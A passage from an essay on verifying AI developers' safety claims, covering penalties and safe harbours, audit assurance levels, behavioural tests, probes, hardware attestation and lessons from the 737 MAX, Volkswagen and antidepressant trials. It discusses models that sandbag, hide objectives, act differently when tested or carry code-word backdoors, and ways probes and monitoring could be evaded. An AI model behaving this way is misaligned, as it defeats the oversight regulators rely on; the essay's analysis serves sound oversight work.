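One reply to O'Neill is that the rules can also reward candour. Under a safe harbour, a developer that promptly reports its own mistake pays a reduced penalty or none. Suppose a developer discovers that a claim it made to the Commission was false, and would face the full $1.2 billion penalty if it admitted this. If the chance of detection is 20%, staying silent has an expected cost of only $240 million, so a safe harbour would have to cut the penalty by more than 80% to make admitting the mistake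 cheaper. If the chance is 5%, the cut would have to be more than 95%. In either case, the cut would have to be larger still if the admission also delayed a release.

Such a generous discount could make developers careless about what they sign, since they could correct it later with little penalty. A regulator could limit the discount to honest mistakes that the developer reports within a few days and before anyone asks about them. California's law lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more, but doesn't guarantee a smaller penalty for doing so. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted, which gives developers some reason to admit infringements early.

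California also considered a bill, SB 813, that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by an accredited private body. It would have rewarded developers for certification rather than candour. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed this session, although Moses lists it among the state's new laws.

A safe harbour also works only for mistakes the developer has noticed. If everyone at the company still believes the fourth run was a formatting fault, nobody there will see anything to report, and the error will be found only if somebody outside it examines the run.

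## Replacing the developer's word with direct checks

An outsider who opened the raw file for the fourth run would see a score above the danger threshold. She wouldn't need to know whether the head of testing was honest or how large a fine he risked by lying. On this view, a reviewer should judge such a high-stakes claim on evidence she has gathered herself and use the developer's report mainly to decide where to look.

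In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for such checks. They think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They also doubt that publishing more information would solve the problem, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. In September 2026, six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. But the accord sets no detailed standard for what the auditor must test, as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out.

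### A check for each claim

To check C1, a reviewer can write her own virology questions and keep them private, so the developer cannot have trained its model on them. She can also rerun some of the developer's own tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, reviewers usually rerun tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Reruns often reveal that the developer made mistakes in carrying out a test, or that the model's answers change with small changes in wording. But a rerun may need a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original test, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the Forum admits that these are often hard to get. A rerun also repeats any flaw in the test's design, such as questions that cover only two of five routes to a weapon.

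Private questions can cover the other three routes, but the reviewer has to assume that the questions drew out everything the model can do and that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. He finds it "very difficult" to make sure that results reveal much beyond the test settings.

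C2 is easier to check, at least in part. A computer can turn a model's file of weights into a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. If the tested and deployed files have the same hash, they contain the same model. A reviewer without access to the files can give both versions the same prompts and compare the answers. If the versions answer differently on 1% of prompts, a reviewer who tries 300 random prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. If they differ on only one prompt in a million, perhaps because somebody trained the deployed version to respond to a code word, the chance is about 0.03%.

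Identical weights aren't enough to settle C2. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which the same model becomes more dangerous because the developer gives it a new tool, loosens a filter or changes which users get which model. The reviewer therefore has to compare whole systems more than once. She also has to assume the developer serves her the same version as its customers.

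For C3, she needs the records of every stage of training, especially the code that scored the model's outputs. She could take 1,000 logged outputs, delete the chain of thought from each, and rerun the scoring code. If the scores stay the same, the chain of thought didn't affect them. This assumes that the logs are genuine, the developer used that code in training, and the records include every stage.

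The developer's compute accounts, which record what its chips were doing and when, help check the last of these assumptions. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records cover 7 million of those hours. The missing 200,000 are too few for a hidden training run that takes 3 million, but enough for a short extra stage that takes 50,000. Adding a penalty on the chain of thought to a declared run would use almost no extra chip time.

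Compute accounts are even less useful for checking C4. If one run of the virology test takes 50 chip-hours, the developer could have run it 4,000 times in the missing chip-hours. The reviewer needs a complete log of test runs with the raw output of each, preferably recorded automatically.

An inspector who only has time to examine a sample is much more likely to discover repeated misreporting than a single case. Suppose the log lists 200 runs and she opens the files for 20 of them at random. If the developer misdescribed ten runs, she has a 66% chance of finding at least one of them. If it misdescribed only one, her chance is 10%. And if an engineer ran a test on a machine outside the logging system, the inspector wouldn't find that run even by reading the entire log.

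For C5, the reviewer can read the incident files and the alerts from any system that monitors staff's use of the model. She should also interview staff, because an incident may not be in the files. If two of 400 employees know about one and she interviews 20 at random, she has about a 10% chance of speaking to either of them, so she would do better to start with the people who handle the alerts. She still has to assume they will talk freely about their employer. The files can also be incomplete without anyone lying. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a flaw that would have let AI agents at OpenAI keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

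### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence each supports. They made the estimates in the table in January 2026 and call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Available now |
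| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, incident information, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment, secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years; full access to models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Sabotage of the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
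| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, reviewers run private tests, try to bypass the model's safeguards and read documents that the developer provides. For evidence about training, they rely on the developer's attestations, and they take its representations "largely at face value". An AAL-1 audit would therefore give officials independent evidence on C1 but almost none on C3. A typical conclusion is that reviewers found no evidence in three weeks that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

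AAL-2 is the lowest level with some check on all five claims. Reviewers base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of internal tests, look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, and compare the deployed model with the one they examined. They also read samples of the training and testing logs and interview staff about how decisions are really made. But they assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They might well catch careless omissions, such as a dozen bad test runs left out of the results, but would probably miss deliberate deception by someone who knew which files they would open.

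Reviewers at AAL-3 can examine any system or decision, and they follow major training runs as they happen. They should be able to detect most concealment if the monitoring works and at least one of them is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that a party sceptical enough to expect the company to exploit every chance to cheat still wouldn't rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high.

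AAL-4 is meant for that sceptic, since its methods should hold up even against a rich and determined company trying to deceive the reviewers. They include destroying sample chips to look for tampering and rewarding whistleblowers who report unexplained computing. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from the verification of arms control treaties. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible, so for now they recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

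They also say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the reviewer should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. This is the same logic as counting a missing test result as a failure.

Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such reviews, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from demand for reviews. That is a reason for some caution about their recommendations, but less of a reason to doubt what they write about the limits of each level, since admitting those limits makes audits harder to sell.

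The fees are small for a large developer, but the delay may be expensive. In the earlier example, releasing a month sooner was worth $100 million in profit, so a three-month delay for an AAL-2 audit would cost about 300 times the fee. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models were appearing roughly every 110 days, so reviewers could finish their work just as the developer replaced the model. Much of what they learned about the company's procedures would still be useful for reviewing the new model, but the old test scores would not.

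No organisation appears to have completed an AAL-2 audit by late November 2026, although the estimated date for readiness has passed. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* mentions plans for pilot audits at his own institute. METR and Redwood came closer in a review of OpenAI's monitoring system, described by CNA. They saw internal code and documents and spoke to some of the technical staff, but had only three weeks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says deeper access was part of the reason METR could drop caveats from another assessment.

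In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, reviewers can get source code, training data and versions of the model saved during training, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is much of the access that AAL-2 requires, but the reports are not out yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

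### What behavioural tests cannot show

Most outside tests give a model questions or tasks and score what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests, however well designed, cannot establish some of the claims officials care about most, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals a hidden objective throughout a test produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

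The same goes for sandbagging on C1. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is hiding its ability, and that a model hiding it would score exactly like a harmless one. The likelihood ratio of a low score is then 1, so a thousand more low scores would leave her estimate at 5%. A high score would be far more informative, because a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence that an ability is present and sufficient support for claims about bias or robustness. A virology test can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is harmless.

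One paper calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. The paper compares what 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments presuppose with the access reviewers routinely get. Of the seven it discusses most closely, it rates California's SB 53 worst.

That rating is open to question because SB 53 asks developers for risk assessments, not for proof that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu anticipate this objection, saying that they are measuring whether anybody could verify the claims, not whether a developer has met its legal duty. They also admit that their ratings are partly normative, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text. But their argument about tests doesn't depend on the ratings, and it would apply to a developer's safety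 case even if no law existed.

A more serious objection is that regulators already approve aircraft and medical devices largely on test evidence and structured safety arguments. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they have to work. Unlike an aircraft wing, some AI models have also behaved differently when they could tell a test from real use.

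They also propose looking inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical tool that uses the numbers inside a model as it runs to estimate, for example, whether the model is answering deceptively. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If a probe caught 95% of sandbagging models with the same false alarm rate, a clean result would lower the official's estimate of the chance that a model is sandbagging from 5% to about 0.3%. If it caught only half of them, her estimate would fall to 2.6%.

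The second figure may be more accurate for a new model, which could represent deception differently from the models in the study. A developer could also train a model so that a probe detects no deception, without changing what the model does in use. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want two more checks. One is to disable the parts of the model that seem to make it refuse dangerous requests and see whether the refusals stop. The other is to compare the model before and after its safety training. They acknowledge that the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. If a voluntary trial fails, they think governments should ask developers to support narrower claims.

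### What hardware and cryptography can prove

Private tests and probes both require someone to combine the reviewer's questions with the developer's model, and each side may be unwilling to hand over what it holds. Hardware attestation offers a way round this. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip runs a program in a protected area, it computes hashes of the program and the model, then uses the key to sign the hashes and the result. Anyone can then check the signature against the manufacturer's public records.

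A reviewer could send her virology test to run in such an area and get back a signed score confirming that this test ran on this model file and produced this result. This would happen without her seeing the weights or the developer seeing her questions. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of a similar arrangement by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

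The signature doesn't show that the questions were good or that the model performed as well as it could. It doesn't show which model the developer later deployed, unless the deployed system also signs its own hash. It also doesn't show whether anyone had already run the same test on another machine. Attestation can therefore support C1 and C2, but it can't establish C4.

Cryptography could help more with C3. During training, a developer could save a copy of the model every few hours and publish hashes of each copy, the data and the scoring code. The hashes would reveal any later change to these files. A reviewer could pick a few intervals between copies at random, repeat the training from the start of each, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. If the intervals form an unbroken sequence from the model's random starting state to the version on sale, there is no gap in which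 to hide an extra training stage. Brundage and colleagues list "proof of training" of this general kind among the records that AAL-3 requires.

Such a proof still has weaknesses. Repeating the training on different hardware gives slightly different numbers, so the reviewer has to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest developer might exploit. A reviewer who checks only a few random intervals can miss a brief change. The model may also have learned from text written by an earlier model whose chain of thought the developer penalised. A hash of the text would not reveal this, because it shows only whether the text has changed.

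A developer can publish a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the computation's inputs. In principle, such a proof could show that the model with a published hash scored below the threshold on a given test, even if only the developer ever held the weights. But the proof takes far more computing than the test, so it is probably impractical for the largest models. Model size also limits what protected chips can do. Seth and Sankarapu think that these chips can handle probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that a full set of internal checks on models with more than about 400 billion is still an aspiration.

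These methods tie a statement to a particular file or computation. None of them alone can prove that no other computation took place. To establish C4 this way, a regulator would need signed records from every suitable chip the developer owned or rented, and some way of knowing how many such chips there were.

### Moving the trust elsewhere

All of these checks still depend on somebody's word. An employee of the developer exported the logs, set up the reviewer's account and told the engineers to expect her. If she searches the incident files with the developer's software, she relies on whoever wrote it. If she reads the developer's documents, she learns how the safeguards are meant to work, which, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, may differ from how they work in practice. Trusting a signed record from a chip requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. The official who reads the reviewer's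 findings hasn't seen the evidence herself. She relies on the reviewer, who is another link in Hardwig's chain and whom the developer may be paying.

Direct checks can't remove the need for trust, but they can make the remaining trust narrower and harder to abuse. A developer can mislead an official with a statement of C4 signed by one executive, who may not even know that it is false. Misleading a reviewer who has the logs, the compute accounts and time with the staff would require one person to delete the fourth run from the log, another to adjust the accounts to match, and the engineer to lie in her interview. Any of them might refuse, make a mistake or report the others. The checks offer less protection if one administrator can edit both the log and the accounts.

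The official also has to take less on trust. She only has to believe that one piece of software recorded every run, rather than that the model is safe or even that no test gave a worse result. Another specialist can examine that software, and what they find will also be useful for the developer's next model.

Another advantage of direct checks over penalties is that they can catch honest mistakes. Nobody lied about the fourth run, yet the signed statement was false. An automatic log would still contain the original score.

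### What close inspection costs

Checks can also change the work they examine. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* that experts often act for reasons that outsiders cannot understand or assess. Experts who have to justify themselves to outsiders may invent reasons that sound acceptable, which is close to O'Neill's worry about evasive reports. Nguyen also worries that experts who comply sincerely may limit themselves to decisions they can justify in terms outsiders understand, and so stop using the judgement that made them worth consulting.

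Suppose an experienced tester thinks a model's wrong answers on virology look odd, as if it could have given the right ones, but she can't yet explain why. She might spend a week following her hunch if nobody is watching, but if she has to account for her time to a reviewer, she may run another standard test instead. The developer may then lose its best chance of discovering that the model is deliberately underperforming.

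Nguyen sees a real conflict between transparency's benefits, such as exposing bias and corruption, and the damage it does to expertise, so he doesn't conclude that outsiders should leave experts alone. His argument is strongest against reviewers who can't follow the experts' reasons. A reviewer who was also a virologist could discuss the tester's hunch and perhaps help her test it. The argument therefore favours expert reviewers over fixed checklists, and Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to have expertise and the freedom to choose their own methods. The argument is also stronger against some checks than others. Comparing two hashes is unlikely to change how anybody thinks, but the continuous access to internal messages about safety that AAL-3 involves might well, if engineers stop writing down doubts they can't yet defend.

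Direct checks also put secrets at risk. Gomez and colleagues find that access to technical information, such as code and logs, gives better assurance than access to policies and organisation charts, but creates more security risk. If a reviewer holds a copy of the weights, a thief has a second place to steal them from, and could then use the model without the developer's safeguards. The transcripts of the virology test might also be dangerous if stolen. Developers also fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA.

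Reviewers can reduce these risks by working on the developer's premises, or by dividing the work so that no one person sees everything. In the OpenAI pilot, the reviewers used devices that never left the building, published only a broad summary, and gave the company the right to redact sensitive information. They couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or a bad result, so selection becomes a problem again. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, and a regulator with the power to demand that version could judge the redactions.

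## When regulators of aircraft, cars and medicines relied on manufacturers

How much checking a regulator needs to do depends partly on how often, and in what ways, companies' reports about their own products are false or incomplete. People who would accept such reports by default have to believe that serious reporting failures are rare or leave signs an official would notice, while those who want direct checks have to believe that these failures are common or harmful enough to justify the cost. AI developers have been legally required to report for little more than a year, so most of the evidence comes from older industries.

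### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of the work of certifying aircraft to manufacturers' own employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing's vice president for safety, security and compliance was also the lead administrator of this arrangement at the company. The committee's investigators listed "conflicted representation" among the main causes of the 737 MAX crashes, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

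One FAA group decided whether the new aircraft was airworthy, and another decided how much extra training pilots of the previous 737 would need to fly it. Boeing wanted the training group to choose "Level B", a few hours on a computer or tablet, because airlines would pay much more for "Level D" training in a full flight simulator. One of Boeing's pilots wrote to a colleague in 2014 that nothing could jeopardise Level B. Boeing admitted the facts in this account in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the Department of Justice.

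In June 2015, Boeing employees briefed the training group on software called MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and made its nose pitch up in a sharp, high-speed turn that airline pilots would not normally make. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a part of the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing told the group, accurately at the time, that MCAS could activate only in that turn, at about Mach 0.6 to 0.8.

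Boeing then widened the range to Mach 0.2–0.8, so MCAS could move the stabiliser at nearly any speed the aircraft flew, including around take-off and landing. Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change but not the training group, which provisionally chose Level B in August 2016. The training group had no independent source of information about the software and relied on a small team of Boeing pilots to pass on whatever mattered. For a time, those pilots didn't know about the change either.

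On 15 November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", he wrote to a colleague, who replied that it wasn't a lie because nobody had told them. Boeing admitted that the two men then deliberately kept the change from the training group. A week later, the chief technical pilot asked the group to delete a mention of MCAS from its report, saying the software worked only outside normal flight. The group agreed, and airlines' manuals left MCAS out too. A jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022, so the finding of deception is based on Boeing's admission.

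The training group learned of the wider range only after Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one. That sensor was faulty, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 after a similar fault, killing 157 people, and US authorities grounded the aircraft three days later.

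Boeing reorganised its engineering department and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty, which was Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A penalty equal to the gain deters lying only if detection is certain. The full $2.5 billion would deter lying if the chance of detection were above about 10%, but most of that money compensated airlines and bereaved families, and Boeing would not have owed it if no aircraft had crashed. The Department of Justice later found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud.

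Investigators disagreed about how widely the blame was shared. In 2021, the Justice Department concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. In their report, the committee's Democratic staff blamed management for a lack of transparency and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight", while Republican members called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

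Both accounts are compatible with the fact that some FAA staff knew about the wider speed range and the agency certified the aircraft anyway. Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the rules. A candid report to the training group might well have led to MCAS being included in the pilots' manuals, but somebody would still have had to object to its reliance on a single sensor. In the terms of the invented safety case, the failure began with C2, because Boeing had accurately described a version of the aircraft that it then changed.

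### Volkswagen's diesel cars

US regulators judged a diesel car's emissions mainly by a laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's cars passed, and officials had more than the company's word for it. California's regulator tested two of the cars in its own laboratory, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, below the limit of about 0.043 grams.

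Regulators couldn't see what the software in Volkswagen's cars did outside the laboratory. The company had programmed it to recognise emissions tests and to run the emissions controls fully only during them.

The discrepancy was discovered because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over five routes in California, covering motorways, cities and hills. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, or roughly 30 to 70 times what it had emitted in the laboratory. The second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, and the third stayed at or below it except on the hilly route.

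The researchers could rule out some innocent explanations. They found no fault codes in any of the three cars. They also started the road tests with warm engines, whereas the laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally raises these emissions, so emissions should have been lower on the road if the cars had behaved consistently. The second car averaged six times the limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, yet it met the limit on flat stretches under cruise control.

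Thompson and colleagues didn't name the manufacturers or accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars. California's regulator then pursued the matter, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) credited the study with raising the alarm. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high emitters sixteen months after the study.

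The project could easily have turned out differently. In slides about it, Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university's team, says that "serendipity played a major role" and recalls proposing a budget of about $194,000 with several options and receiving about $69,000.

The European Union has required on-road emissions tests for new car models since 2017. But ICCT (2020) said that more measurements from real driving were still needed to reveal unreported defects and unidentified defeat devices, which are software or hardware that switches off emissions controls.

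A car that detects when it is being tested is the closest mechanical counterpart to an AI model that sandbags. An outside reviewer who repeated the official test exactly, on the right car and with accurate instruments, would have confirmed the false result. Exposing it required a measurement under conditions the manufacturer had not prepared for.

### Antidepressant trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had good information about antidepressants, but the doctors who prescribed them did not. The FDA requires a company to register every trial it intends to use in an application for approval, and to specify in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. The company must then report the results those methods give. It also hands over the raw data, which the agency's statisticians analyse themselves. As a result, a company can't quietly drop a registered trial that went badly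 or report to the FDA only the results that look best.

Doctors relied on medical journals and could not easily tell what was missing from them. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, some from its website and others from colleagues who had used the Freedom of Information Act. The reviews covered 74 trials involving 12,564 patients, and the researchers searched for a published article on each trial.

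| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 5 | 3 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen positive results in 94% of them, but the FDA knew that only 51% of all 74 trials were positive. The drugs worked better than a placebo in both sets of data, but their measured advantage was about a third larger in the journals (0.41 standard deviations) than in the FDA's data (0.31).

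Most of the distortion came from unpublished trials. The rest came from 11 trials that the published articles presented as successes, although the FDA had not judged them positive. In each, the result for the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was not statistically significant. Two of the articles gave that result less prominence than a better one, and the other nine left it out. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had held back bad results, journals had rejected them, or both.

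From these counts, we can calculate the kind of likelihood ratio that an official had to guess for a developer's clean report. A trial that the FDA judged positive had a 97% chance of being published as positive, and any other trial had a 31% chance. A trial was therefore about 3.2 times as likely to be published as positive if the FDA had judged it positive, which happens to match the ratio in the invented example.

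The absence of a trial from the journals was much more revealing, since 22 of the 23 unpublished trials had not been positive. But readers could infer a result from that absence only if they knew the trial had taken place, and doctors who relied on journals didn't.

Medical journals began to require public registration of trials in 2005, and a 2007 law required companies to report results. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. By their count, the share of negative trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell by half. The sample was small, and the new rules may not be the only cause of the improvement.

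Negative trials of newer drugs can still go unpublished. For one of these drugs, vilazodone, journals published two trials, both positive. The FDA knew of five more, all negative, when it approved the drug. Turner and colleagues list no public registry number for any of the five.

Even complete trial results can be misleading, because researchers decide how to label what happened to each patient. According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, a commentary arguing for wider disclosure, some suicidal thoughts and attempts among patients on antidepressants went unreported because researchers had recorded them as emotional lability, treatment failures or drop-outs. A regulator counting suicide attempts in the data would have missed them. An AI developer could similarly hand over a complete log of internal incidents and still hide a serious one by labelling it "tool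 error".

### Lying, selection and honest error

These cases contain three kinds of failure, which need different remedies. The first is lying, and Volkswagen's is the clearest case because engineers built the deception into the product. By its own admission, Boeing also deceived the training group after November 2016. The threat of penalties for deceiving regulators didn't stop either company. Both may have expected not to be caught, so this doesn't refute the view that penalties can make reports credible. But it does suggest that regulators should put more effort into detection before they raise the fines.

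The lies also count against accepting manufacturers' reports by default. An official could have read Volkswagen's test results or Boeing's briefing closely and found no reason to doubt them. Looking for evidence that the companies were reliable would have helped only slightly more. Boeing had been making 737 airliners for half a century. It had settled with the FAA in 2015 over safety and quality problems, but an official could hardly have inferred from the settlement that Boeing's pilots would conceal a change to the flight controls.

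Selective reporting explains most of what went wrong with the published antidepressant trials. This case gives the strongest support to disclosure rules, because the FDA largely solved the problem for itself by requiring companies to register trials and fix their analyses in advance. The agency didn't have to judge any company's character or repeat any trials. The rules worked partly because companies had to come to the FDA for approval, and because a clinical trial involves hundreds of patients and is hard to hide. An AI developer can run a test in an afternoon, so a register of its tests would need better policing.

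Honest error is less obvious in these cases but may be the most common of the three. For some months, the Boeing pilots who dealt with the training group believed what they had told it. The House committee also found that Boeing's engineers had made faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS. The chief project engineer, it found, had approved the software without fully understanding it, so his signature would have added little to a safety case.

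The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them which switches would cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention using the switches, so the next crew didn't learn how the problem had been solved. Nothing suggests that he meant to mislead anyone. Mistakes like these are a reason for direct checks and for rules on what a report must contain.

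An honest error can also turn into concealment. When the chief technical pilot wrote that he had lied "unknowingly", he had discovered his mistake and could still have corrected it. Boeing probably faced no penalty yet, so a safe harbour from fines would have given it nothing. But a correction might have made it lose Level B, which it valued at hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator that wants companies to correct their errors needs to learn of a change before a sale depends on keeping quiet about it. The FAA could easily have done this by having its airworthiness staff tell the training group about every change to the flight controls.

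### Where self-reporting has worked

Scandals alone are a poor basis for judging self-reporting. The FAA has delegated certification work for decades, and flying became much safer over the same period. The House committee called the two MAX crashes "extraordinary" in light of the advances of the previous twenty years. If manufacturers' engineers routinely misled the FAA about serious safety risks, there would probably be many more crashes.

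Aviation's safety record is good evidence that the whole system works, but weaker evidence that manufacturers' reports are accurate. Aircraft have backup systems and trained pilots, which can prevent a crash even when a report is false. The day before the Lion Air disaster, a crew safely landed an aircraft about which Boeing had misled the FAA, and any safety statistics would have counted that flight as a success. Investigators also recover the wreckage after a crash and publish their findings, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to be careful. An AI model's failures may be harder to trace to a false statement in a safety case.

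Environmental regulation offers more direct evidence. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA may reduce or waive penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to policing themselves. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that did so later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted enforcement effort away from these companies, which Toffel and Short concluded was warranted.

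In an earlier version of their study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that promised to police themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean compliance records, and they found no such effect among those with worse records. Short also found that regulators get more from these promises by watching companies than by warning them, according to *Virtue or Else* in Stanford Social Innovation Review.

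These results support safe harbours and Hume's and Fricker's demand for evidence about the particular source, and they suggest that a track record can supply some of that evidence. But they concern companies that reported their own violations, and officials have least reason to doubt a company when it gives bad news about itself. The results don't show how many other companies had violations and said nothing. A developer that admits a serious incident may deserve lighter supervision, but its admission gives the regulator no reason to believe another developer that says it knows of none.

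### Why scandals cannot give a base rate

None of this shows how often manufacturers' reports are false. Suppose a regulator has accepted 1,000 reports, and five later cause scandals. Perhaps 50 were false and a tenth of those came to light, or only 10 were false and half of those came to light. The public record would be the same in both cases, but the rate of false reports would be 5% in the first and 1% in the second.

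Cases become famous because someone discovered them and the harm was large, so they aren't necessarily typical. If the university's researchers had tested three other cars, Volkswagen might have passed for an example of successful self-reporting for years longer. A regulator that looks harder will also find more false reports, even if companies have become more honest.

The antidepressant study comes closer to a base rate, because it covered every registered trial of the 12 drugs and not just the notorious ones. But it measured how accurately journals reported the trials, not how accurately companies reported to the FDA. The share of trials that went unpublished also varied widely, from none for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. Each drug had only a handful of trials, so some of this variation is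 chance, but an official who applied the average to a particular company could be badly wrong.

A regulator could estimate how often accepted reports are false by re-inspecting a random sample of them. If it re-inspected 100 and found three false, the true rate would probably be between about 0.6% and 8.5%. If it found none, the rate would probably be below 3%. The sample would have to be random because inspectors who follow their suspicions will find more false reports than average, which helps enforcement but would overstate the rate. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, used random re-checks.

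The inspectors would also need a method that could detect false reports. Officials who checked Volkswagen's reports by repeating the laboratory test would have found no false ones. If a method catches only half of the false reports, finding three in 100 suggests that about 6% are false. Checks are also much less useful if the manufacturer does them. In the EPA's programme for testing heavy diesel engines in use, the manufacturers run the tests. According to its page *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines*, the agency publishes the results as it receives them, apart from redactions of confidential business information.

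AI developers publish too few reports for a regulator to sample them in this way. If ten developers each published two safety cases a year, a regulator would need five years to collect 100, and by then the early ones would describe obsolete models. The regulator could sample individual claims instead, since 20 safety cases with five claims each would provide 100 claims in a year. But claims from the same developer tend to be true or false together, so these 100 claims would provide less information than 100 independent reports. The regulator would also have to give a separate rate for each kind of claim, because a low rate for C1 would be weak evidence of a low rate for C4.

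## What outside reviewers of AI developers could confirm

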